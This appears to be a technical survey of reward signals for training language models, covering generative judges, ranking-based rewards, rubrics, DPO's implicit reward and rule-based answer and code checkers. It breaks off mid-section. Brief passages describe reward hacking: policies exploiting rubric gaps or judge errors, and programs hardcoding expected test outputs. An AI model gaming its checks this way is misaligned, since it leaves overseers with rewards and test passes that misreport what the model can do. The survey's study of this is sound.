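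Its training resembles RM-R1's. The DeepSeek team first had models write judgements on labelled data, kept those whose scores agreed with the labels, and dropped cases that were too easy. They trained the judge to imitate the remaining judgements, then trained it further with GRPO. The reward was +1 when the judge gave the best response the highest score (or gave a lone response the right score), and −1 otherwise.

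Principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct scores raised it to 77.8%, but that filter relied on knowing the right answers, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to what is achievable in practice. Training appears to capture some of this gain, since the trained judge's overall score fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without principles.

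On a scale from 1 to 10, good responses to the same prompt will often tie at 7 or 8. Liu and colleagues get a finer scale by sampling the judgement several times and adding up the scores. With 32 samples, the total can range from 32 to 320. Each sample also uses its own principles, so a response that does well on only one reading of the task gains less. Averaging the scores would give the same ranking.

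They also trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgement is correct and used it to discard the worse half of the samples before adding up the scores. The table gives the average over four sets of benchmark results.

| Reward model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud (writes a critique, then a scoring head gives the number) | 68.5 | 68.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
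| DeepSeek-GRM, worse half discarded | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

A scalar model built from the same base and compatible data scored 68.6, slightly better than DeepSeek-GRM with a single random sample. DeepSeek-GRM scored higher only with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling can't help a scalar model, which always gives the same text the same score. CLoud gained little from it for a similar reason, since its scores hardly varied between samples even though its critiques varied a lot.

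Despite its overall average, DeepSeek-GRM did worse than the scalar model on the benchmark of tasks with checkable answers. It scored 63.2, even with 32 samples and the filter, while the scalar model scored 66.7. This seems to conflict with RM-R1's strong results in mathematics and code. One plausible explanation is that RM-R1's instructions make it solve the problem before judging the answers, while a critique based on principles can overlook a wrong answer.

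The two projects also had different results with long reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged 300 test cases less well than a 236-billion-parameter model trained to judge by imitation. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they raised their judge's reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They had trained the judge at each of those lengths, so its skill may come from that training rather than from the length itself.

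All of these results are rankings on fixed benchmarks. Liu and colleagues left using their judge in reinforcement learning to future work, and Wang and colleagues studied generative judges in that role in August 2026.

### The probability of the winning letter

A judge that names a winner scores each response only as a win or a loss, so developers often use the probability the judge assigns to the response winning as a finer reward. The policy writes a comparison response by choosing its most likely token at every step, and the judge compares each sampled response with it. If the sampled response is labelled A, its reward is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives to the letter A.

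Wang and colleagues tested whether this conversion preserves a generative judge's strengths. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 40,500 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model ranked responses clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and measured the policy on AlpacaEval2, which reports how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to GPT-4's. The policy scored 31.4% with the generative reward and 30.5% with the scalar reward. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 35.8% and 33.2%, but on WildBench, another test of open-ended chat, the scalar reward gave the higher score, 49.8 against 48.3.

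The generative judge had a slight advantage in this comparison because it was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, while the scalar model was not. This makes the small size of the gain in training more striking.

Their explanation is that the probability stops carrying information once the judge reasons. By the time the judge writes its final letter, its own text has already settled which response is better, so it gives that letter a probability close to 1. When they examined a judge that rates single responses after reasoning, the probabilities fell out like this:

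| Probability of a favourable verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

Suppose four responses all beat the comparison response and receive rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. GRPO magnifies these small differences, so the last response gets an advantage of −1.51, although the 0.02 between its reward and the highest may reflect only how firmly the judge worded its reasoning.

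Removing the reasoning makes the probabilities smoother but loses much of what made the judge good. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval2 without the judge's reasoning and 35.8% with it. A later comparison in the same paper shows that averaging the probabilities over many sampled judgements didn't help either.

### Counting wins

Wang and colleagues address this problem by asking the judge only which of two responses is better. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each response earns 0.1 for every other response it beats, so rewards range from 0 to 0.7. To reduce noise, the judge can vote eight times on each pair, with the majority deciding.

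Cycles need separate treatment. Suppose that among three responses the judge prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. The method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, a principle known as the Kemeny rule. Finding the exact answer is slow for large groups, so a program approximates it:

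1. It takes the pair with the largest margin, A over B, and fixes that order.
2. It fixes the pair with the next largest margin, B over C.
3. It drops the verdict for C over A, because that would close the cycle.

The ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, and the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. The step needs repeated votes to work as intended, because with a single vote per pair every margin is the same and the program has no basis for choosing which verdict to drop.

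In a second version, the judge compares each response with a set of anchors, which are responses that a frozen reference policy generated before training. The response earns a reward of 0.1 for each anchor it beats. The anchors stay the same as the policy improves, so a given reward means the same thing throughout training.

The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. ArenaHardV2 is a set of 500 difficult user requests, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

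| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Letter probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Letter probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 |
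| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Wang and colleagues report gains from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0 to 11.2 on ArenaHardV2. The two starting scores come from different versions of the baseline, and the final scores include the extra votes. With one vote per comparison, anchors add 3.6 points on AlpacaEval2 over the judge that reasons, and voting adds another 1.9. The gain on ArenaHardV2 is about 16 more wins in 500, which would be weak evidence by itself. But win counting also beat letter probabilities on AlpacaEval2 with the smaller judge, with policies that don't reason, and with a policy from a different model family.

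Win counting uses more judgements, but that does not fully explain its advantage. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the team gave the probability method the same number of judgements. The policy scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval2 with averaged probabilities and 32.8% with majority voting, compared with 36.4% when wins were counted within the group.

The paper is unclear about how many comparisons each version needs. It says the number grows with m log m for a group of m responses, but then calls this growth quadratic. The algorithm in its appendix compares every pair, which takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons and is quadratic. Eight responses therefore need 28 comparisons. With n anchors the number is m × n, so the eight anchors in the main experiments need 64, more than twice as many. For a group of eight responses, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors, and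 eight anchors reduce it only for groups of more than 17 responses.

The argument for ranking within the group also has a gap. Wang and colleagues want the difference between two rewards to reflect the difference in quality. But once the method has a consistent ranking of eight responses, the rewards are always 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, which GRPO turns into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Eight nearly identical responses therefore get the same spread as eight that range from excellent to useless. Anchors handle this better, since two equally good responses tend to beat the same anchors. However, if the policy improves until all its responses beat every anchor, they all get the same reward and provide no training signal.

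### Anchors that keep up with the policy

*RankBuffer* (September 2026) describes a method that updates the anchors during training. For each prompt, it stores a short list of earlier responses, initially four, ordered from worst to best. The judge reads the whole list with one new response and states where that response belongs. If several new responses fall in the same gap, the judge ranks them in one further step. The method then assigns evenly spaced rewards based on the final order, from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best.

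The list then changes by fixed rules. A response that beats every anchor can become the new top anchor, and one that loses to every anchor can become the new bottom anchor. When three or more responses fall into one gap, the middle one becomes an anchor. An anchor leaves the list after three passes through the data in which no response landed next to it.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts. The judge was a larger Qwen model with no special training. The averages cover four chat and writing benchmarks.

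| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 31.1 | 35.0 |
| Written score from 0 to 10 | 72.7 | 53.1 |
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 71.7 | 51.6 |
| Ordered list of anchors | 82.8 | 57.3 |
| Knockout tournament (a method called ArenaRL) | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| Wins within the group | 82.9 | 57.7 |

Ranking responses within the group again worked better than scoring them separately, this time with a judge that had not been fine-tuned. The ordered list did almost as well with about a third of the judge calls. The same judge model supplied the rewards and scored the benchmarks, so part of the rise from 31.1 to over 80 probably comes from the policy learning to write what that judge scores highly. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because they all used the same judge.

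The fixed anchors did worse than plain scores, contrary to the results of Wang and colleagues. *RankBuffer* adapted their method by using seven public responses from other models as anchors, whereas Wang and colleagues used responses from a reference policy. The policy may have become better than the public responses during training. In the ordered list, which started from four public responses by other models, responses that the policy wrote during training soon filled most of the top places, and freezing the list after the first pass lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0. But when the first anchors came from the policy itself, freezing the list raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5. So having anchors close to the policy's own level may matter more than constantly updating them.

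### Rubrics: fixed criteria, graded by a model

The judge in these experiments also read a rubric with three to five criteria for each prompt, weighted from 1 to 5. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM generate their criteria each time they judge, whereas a rubric fixes them in advance, so every response to a prompt is judged by the same criteria and developers can inspect the text before training starts. If the criteria are yes-or-no questions, the rubric is a checklist. Suppose a checklist has three items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response passes the first two. Its reward is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

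Language models can also write the criteria, alone or with people, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The judge either grades a response on each criterion separately or considers all the criteria in one pass. In *RankBuffer*, a DeepSeek model wrote the rubrics by reading seven ranked answers to each prompt and noting what separated the better ones from the worse. These criteria describe differences among those seven answers, so they may do little to distinguish between a stronger policy's responses.

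A policy can exploit a gap in the rubric or an error by the grading model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites judges that approved a response that was just a colon.

A rubric also doesn't ensure a good score. Most rubric methods, including *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) by Gunjal and colleagues, score each response by itself, and *RankBuffer* argues that such scores bunch together within a group. Its written-score baseline used the same rubrics and judge as its ranking method but averaged four points less. In the same experiments, GDPO, which grades each criterion separately and rescales each criterion's scores before combining them, averaged 48.6, compared with 53.1 when the judge read the whole rubric and wrote one score. Because GDPO changes both the grading and the rescaling, the result doesn't show which change lowered the average.

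## Learning from preference pairs without a separate reward model

Methods that use scalar reward models or trained judges train a second network on preference pairs, then use it to score the policy's responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips that network and trains the policy directly on the pairs. The policy generates no responses during training, so the loop looks like ordinary supervised learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that this procedure still fits a reward, which can be computed from the policy's probabilities.

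### From the KL penalty to an implicit reward

The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, in which the policy π should earn a high reward r without drifting too far from the reference model π_ref:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses, and the constant β sets how much drift costs. There are four steps from here to DPO's loss:

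1. The best policy for any given reward has an exact formula, π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, for a response y to a given prompt. It scales up the reference model's probability for each response according to its reward. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Z is the sum of the scaled values over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
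2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy: r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every text the model could write, which is impossible in practice.
3. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels.
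4. The policy in training takes the place of the unknown best policy, and training adjusts its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The resulting loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −120 to −110. Its implicit reward is then 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. If the log-probability of the rejected response falls from −95 to −97, its implicit reward is −0.2. The difference between the two rewards is 1.2, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1.2) = 0.77. The table compares this case (second row) with three others.

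| Preferred response, log-probability | Rejected response, log-probability | Implicit rewards | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120, unchanged | −95, unchanged | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −120 to −110 | −95 to −97 | 1.0 and −0.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| −120 to −125 | −95 to −112 | −0.5 and −1.7 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| −120 to −122 | −95 to −85 | −0.2 and 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.46 |

In the second row, the policy is still about 440,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one, because the rejected response's log-probability is 13 higher (−97 against −110). The implicit reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability rather than how high it is. This is useful for scoring, since long responses have low probabilities whatever their quality. But a policy can therefore rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the worse response.

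The third row has the same loss as the second although the preferred response has become less likely. DPO only needs the rejected response to fall further. This does happen in training, according to earlier work cited by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

As with a scalar model, pairs that the reward ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. When Rafailov's team removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

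### How general the equivalence is

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term doesn't affect which policy is best.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter, which shifts probability between the first response and the second. If most of the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third, DPO makes the first more likely because it is preferred to the third. The added probability has to come from the second response,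 which is the best of the three, so the average reward falls.

A separate reward model could avoid this by learning all three rewards from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning would then move the one-parameter policy towards the second response. So DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the policy is flexible enough. The example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in language models, which have billions of parameters.

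### Why surveys call it model-free

Wu calls DPO model-free because it needs no dedicated reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training simpler and more stable. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the log-ratio still acts as a reward model.

During DPO training, no separate model judges the policy's responses. After training, developers can freeze the policy and use it, together with its reference model, to score responses from any source. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, tests a DPO-trained model in this way. When a frozen DPO model scores another policy's responses, it is a separate language model, so its reward is model-based in the same sense as a scalar reward model's.

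The implicit reward can also be split into one contribution per token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that use these contributions as token-level rewards in reinforcement learning. Other methods use them to score the individual steps of a solution, with training labels only for whether the whole response was correct. An explicit reward model that scores steps usually needs people to label each one.

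One later variant, KTO, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Another, SimPO, drops the reference model and uses the response's average log-probability per token as the reward.

### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

In theory the implicit reward can match an explicit one, but researchers have found that it often doesn't. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets separately, each time testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, mostly of chat and summaries.

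On the held-out pairs, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five settings and 7% lower at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the responses changed (to ones written by a different model).

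A few percentage points of reward model accuracy can matter when the reward guides further training. Lin's team tested this with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels the better ones, and the policy trains on the new pairs. A 2-billion-parameter policy scored 10.1% on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised its score to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

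On *RMGAP*, the DPO-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averages 55.4, compared with 70.0 for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size. The two models learned from different data, so the gap has several possible causes. Even Lin and colleagues used different learning rates and numbers of epochs for the two kinds of reward.

Razin and colleagues removed these differences. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and training settings. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the reward. They repeated every run with three random seeds and checked that both kinds fitted the training data almost perfectly.

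One set of models learned from 2,000 pairs of general chat responses from UltraFeedback, and the other from 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. To test sensitivity to wording, the team had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

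| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
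| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model did better than the implicit model on every version of the chat test, and on the paraphrased pairs it did better in all 18 matched comparisons. But the implicit model scored 22 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics and almost 8 points higher on its code, and the two tied on RewardMATH. The gap in RewardBench's mathematics is large partly because the explicit model did hardly better than guessing. Razin's team don't explain why implicit rewards do well on new subjects.

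On RewardBench mathematics, the implicit model scored 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. The mathematics-trained model ranked unseen RewardMATH solutions almost perfectly, so it had apparently learned features of how that dataset's solutions are written, and these didn't carry over to another set of mathematics problems.

Razin's results broadly agree with Lin's, which came mainly from tests on chat and summaries. The two studies differ on familiar data, where Lin's team found a tie and Razin's team found a ten-point gap. Razin's small training set may be one reason for the difference. It is also a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, since developers usually train reward models on tens of thousands of pairs or more.

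### Why rewording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin's team looked for the cause in what a single training update does to the score of a response that the model hasn't seen. They first simplified the problem by holding the hidden states fixed and training only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change in the new response's score is then

change = c × h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

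where c is a positive number and each h is the hidden state at the end of a response. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good response should gain too, even if it has no words in common with the original.

An implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose the preferred response is the single word "yes" and the rejected one is "no". Each token has its own vector in the last layer of a language model, and the update changes the vectors for "yes" and "no" but not those for "certainly" and "nope". The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" may still shift, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but they shift by the same factor. Their rewards therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the model can rank them no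 better than chance. Razin's team prove this for all one-token responses that don't appear in the training data.

With longer responses, the learned reward can rank paraphrases less accurately than guessing would. An update that makes "yes" more likely at some point in a sentence makes other words that would fit there, such as "certainly", less likely. Similarly, making "no" less likely makes "nope" more likely. The reward can therefore fall for a good paraphrase and rise for a bad one.

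To test the prediction, the team trained small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models 1.9%. All the weights were free to change in this experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed hidden states.

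Two other possible causes made little difference when the team tested them on an 8-billion-parameter model. An explicit model still handled rewording better than the implicit reward when it averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens instead of using only the last token's. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't help.

The team also tried a simple generative judge, which reads a response and answers whether it is correct, with the probability of the word "Yes" serving as the reward. It scored 66.7% on the paraphrased chat pairs, close to the explicit model's 68.7%. The judge uses the same word-predicting layer as an implicit reward model, so the implicit model's weakness comes from scoring a response by the probability of the response's own words, not from lacking a separate scoring head.

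Explicit models had the further advantage of spreading their scores more widely in these experiments. The typical gap between the two scores in an UltraFeedback test pair was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. The work on reward variance showed that widely spread scores give a policy more to learn from in reinforcement learning, so an implicit reward could be a weaker training signal even where it ranks responses equally well.

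### A scorer that can't write the answer

Before this work, some researchers had suggested a different explanation. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising the reward of a correct response means making the model more likely to write it. If writing correct answers is harder than recognising them, an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task than a model that only scores responses.

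Razin's team prove that an implicit reward model can learn to score responses accurately without learning to write correct ones. It can score every correct response above every wrong one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion tries, the implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still write a correct answer only about once in seven million tries.

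They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested them on 200 more.

| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
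| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes written by the model | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly better at recognising valid routes, even though it wrote none when given one attempt per network. So difficulty in generating answers can't be the general reason implicit rewards rank them less well.

The gap between writing and checking may still matter for the policy. Developers usually run DPO to get a model that writes good responses, but here the training succeeded by its own measure and produced a model that couldn't do the task. Razin and colleagues accept that this gap may help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with RLHF.

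### Comparisons with no fitted reward at all

DPO avoids a separate reward model but still fits a reward. A few algorithms learn from comparisons without fitting one. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) present one such algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. They avoid reward models because these overfit their training data and misjudge responses unlike those in it. BSAD is model-free in both senses, since it learns neither a reward model nor a model of how actions change the state.

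BSAD is designed for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a limited set of states and a limited set of actions in each state. It works backwards from the last step:

1. At a given state, it picks two actions to compare.
2. It tries each action M times and completes every attempt with the best later actions it has already found.
3. A person sees the two batches of M attempts and says which has the higher average quality.
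4. BSAD records the result and repeats the comparison with various pairs, until one action clearly wins more than half the time against every other.
5. Once it has settled the best action for every state at that step, it moves one step earlier.

BSAD needs batches because the action with the best average can lose most single comparisons. Suppose a risky action earns 10 points one time in ten and 0.9 points otherwise, while a safe action always earns 1. The risky action averages 1.81, but a person who compares single attempts will prefer the safe one 90% of the time. In batches of seven or more, the risky batch contains at least one 10-point result more than half the time, and one such result lifts its average above 1. On a toy problem of this type, BSAD settled on the wrong policy with batches of two or four and found the right one with larger batches.

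Zhang's team prove that BSAD finds the best policy with high probability. For S states, A actions and H steps, the number of attempts it needs grows at most in proportion to S × A³ × H³ × M. It also grows when two actions win almost equally often or when some states are hard to reach. The proof needs several assumptions:

- One fixed policy is the best from every state, with a single best action in each.
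- Every state is reachable.
- The person always picks the batch with the higher average, without error.
- The batches are large enough. The required size grows with the square of the largest possible reward and shrinks with the square of the smallest difference in value between a best action and an alternative.

BSAD doesn't estimate a reward, but its proof assumes that one exists and that people's judgements follow it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

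Assuming that answers are error-free can remove useful information. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if people always pick the better of two single attempts, their answers may not determine the best policy. These answers show which attempt is better but not by how much. Noisy answers can also show the size of the difference. For example, if people follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer one attempt 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1. BSAD has to recover the size of the difference from batches.

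Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach to BSAD by turning comparisons back into rewards. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that agree with the comparisons so far. When a standard learning algorithm needs the reward for an attempt, the method uses this set to provide it if the functions roughly agree. Otherwise, people repeatedly compare the attempt with a fixed baseline, and the method converts the win rate into a reward. The learning algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons people make depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long training takes. However, the method requires knowing in advance how differences in reward translate into win rates.

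In Zhang's experiments, BSAD learned about as well as a standard algorithm given the true rewards, and it ran about 34 times faster than a version of Wang's method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward models now standard in RLHF may be unnecessary. Their evidence is a proof for small, enumerable tasks and an experiment with two steps and a few states.

Language models are far outside that range. In text generation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, and BSAD keeps a separate record for every pair of actions in every state. A single state has about ten billion pairs, and each comparison would require a person to read two batches of responses and correctly judge which is better on average. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward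 Inference* (2024) pursues the same goal with policy gradients, which adjust a policy's weights and so don't need a table of states. The closest method in current use rewards responses by how many comparisons they win, but a language model does the comparing, which makes the reward model-based again.

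## Rules, answer checkers and program tests

DPO and related methods need comparisons between responses. When a task has a known answer, or a program can test the result, developers can have a program compute the reward instead. Lambert and colleagues named this practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek-R1 then made it popular by combining such rewards with GRPO. DeepSeek chose rules over a neural reward model because rules are harder to hack.

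A checker is a program, so it can have bugs or test the wrong thing. Some researchers nevertheless trust rewards from checkers completely. Gupta and Joshi cite one paper that calls exact matching unhackable and a survey that argues a policy can't trick a compiler.

### Checking an answer

Take a probability problem whose known answer is 1/2, and a response that ends with 0.5 in a box. The checker has three steps:

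1. **Extract the final answer.** The checker finds the last boxed expression and ignores everything else, which leaves 0.5.
2. **Normalise both answers.** It removes differences that don't affect the value, such as spaces and alternative commands for typesetting a fraction. Here both answers stay as they are.
3. **Test equivalence.** A character-by-character comparison finds that 1/2 and 0.5 differ, so the reward is 0. A numerical comparison converts the fraction to 0.5, so the reward is 1. A symbolic comparison has an algebra program subtract one answer from the other, gets zero, and also gives a reward of 1.

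The choice in the third step can affect whether a correct answer is accepted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem whose known answer was 448/15625. The policy answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match checker rejected it.

Extraction errors can also lead a checker to accept wrong responses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested checkers on 120 wrong responses to simple arithmetic problems. A checker that looked for the right number without requiring a marked final answer accepted 100 of them. Requiring the mark cut this to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers cut it to zero. In a separate test, a strict checker based on the algebra program SymPy avoided the errors of a more lenient one but could read fewer answer formats.

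Numerical comparisons need some tolerance, or they would reject 0.33333 as an answer to 1/3. A common choice is a relative difference of one part in 10,000. When the known answer is 10,000 or more, this tolerance also accepts answers that are off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xin (2026) found that tolerance problem while auditing four checker configurations for *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Every rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Two of the configurations use Math-Verify, an open library from Hugging Face that can read either plain expressions or LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics.

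| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, then fractions against decimals |
| Cascade (characters, then numbers, then SymPy) | 87.3% | Answers it couldn't read (parsing errors) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

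Both Math-Verify configurations rejected a correct answer of 1/2 because a full stop followed it. The text normaliser failed on 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the plain-expression configuration failed on 19.1%. The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers.

The exact ranking is less certain than the spread. Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is meant to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets of rewrites. Without the 2,000 answers that Xin made up to cover rare formats, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade scores slightly higher than the text normaliser. Xin also didn't test Math-Verify with its two ways of reading combined, a setup Cai's team used in one comparison.

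Policies don't write all of these variants equally often, so the audit can't show how many real responses a checker would reject. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, with differences in language, formatting or notation the most common reason the rule had rejected them. This figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not the share of correct responses that were rejected. If a rule accepts 400 correct responses and rejects 100 responses, 38 of which are correct, it has rejected only 38 of 438 correct responses, or about 9%.

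*TinyV* (2025) addresses this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks only the answers the rule rejects. This raised the policy's final score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often this small model accepts wrong answers.

The known answer can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the responses that a checker had marked wrong were correct. The checker had rejected them because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

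### Running a program against tests

For code, the reward comes from running the response:

1. The checker takes the code from the response and starts it in a sandbox, an isolated process that can't affect the rest of the system, with a time limit.
2. It calls the requested function with a set of inputs.
3. It compares each returned value with the expected one.
4. The reward is 1 if every test passes. A wrong value, an error or a timeout makes it 0.

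Tests cover only some inputs. If the tests for a factorial function check only the inputs 3 and 5, a program can pass by returning the stored answers 6 and 120 without calculating anything. Developers therefore hide some tests from the policy.

To measure what each safeguard contributes, Ray tested 100 wrong programs for small tasks such as reversing a string. A checker that accepted any program that printed the expected text let 55 through. Checking the returned value instead reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. This result covers only faults that Ray had designed.

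Established test suites have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi collect several audits:

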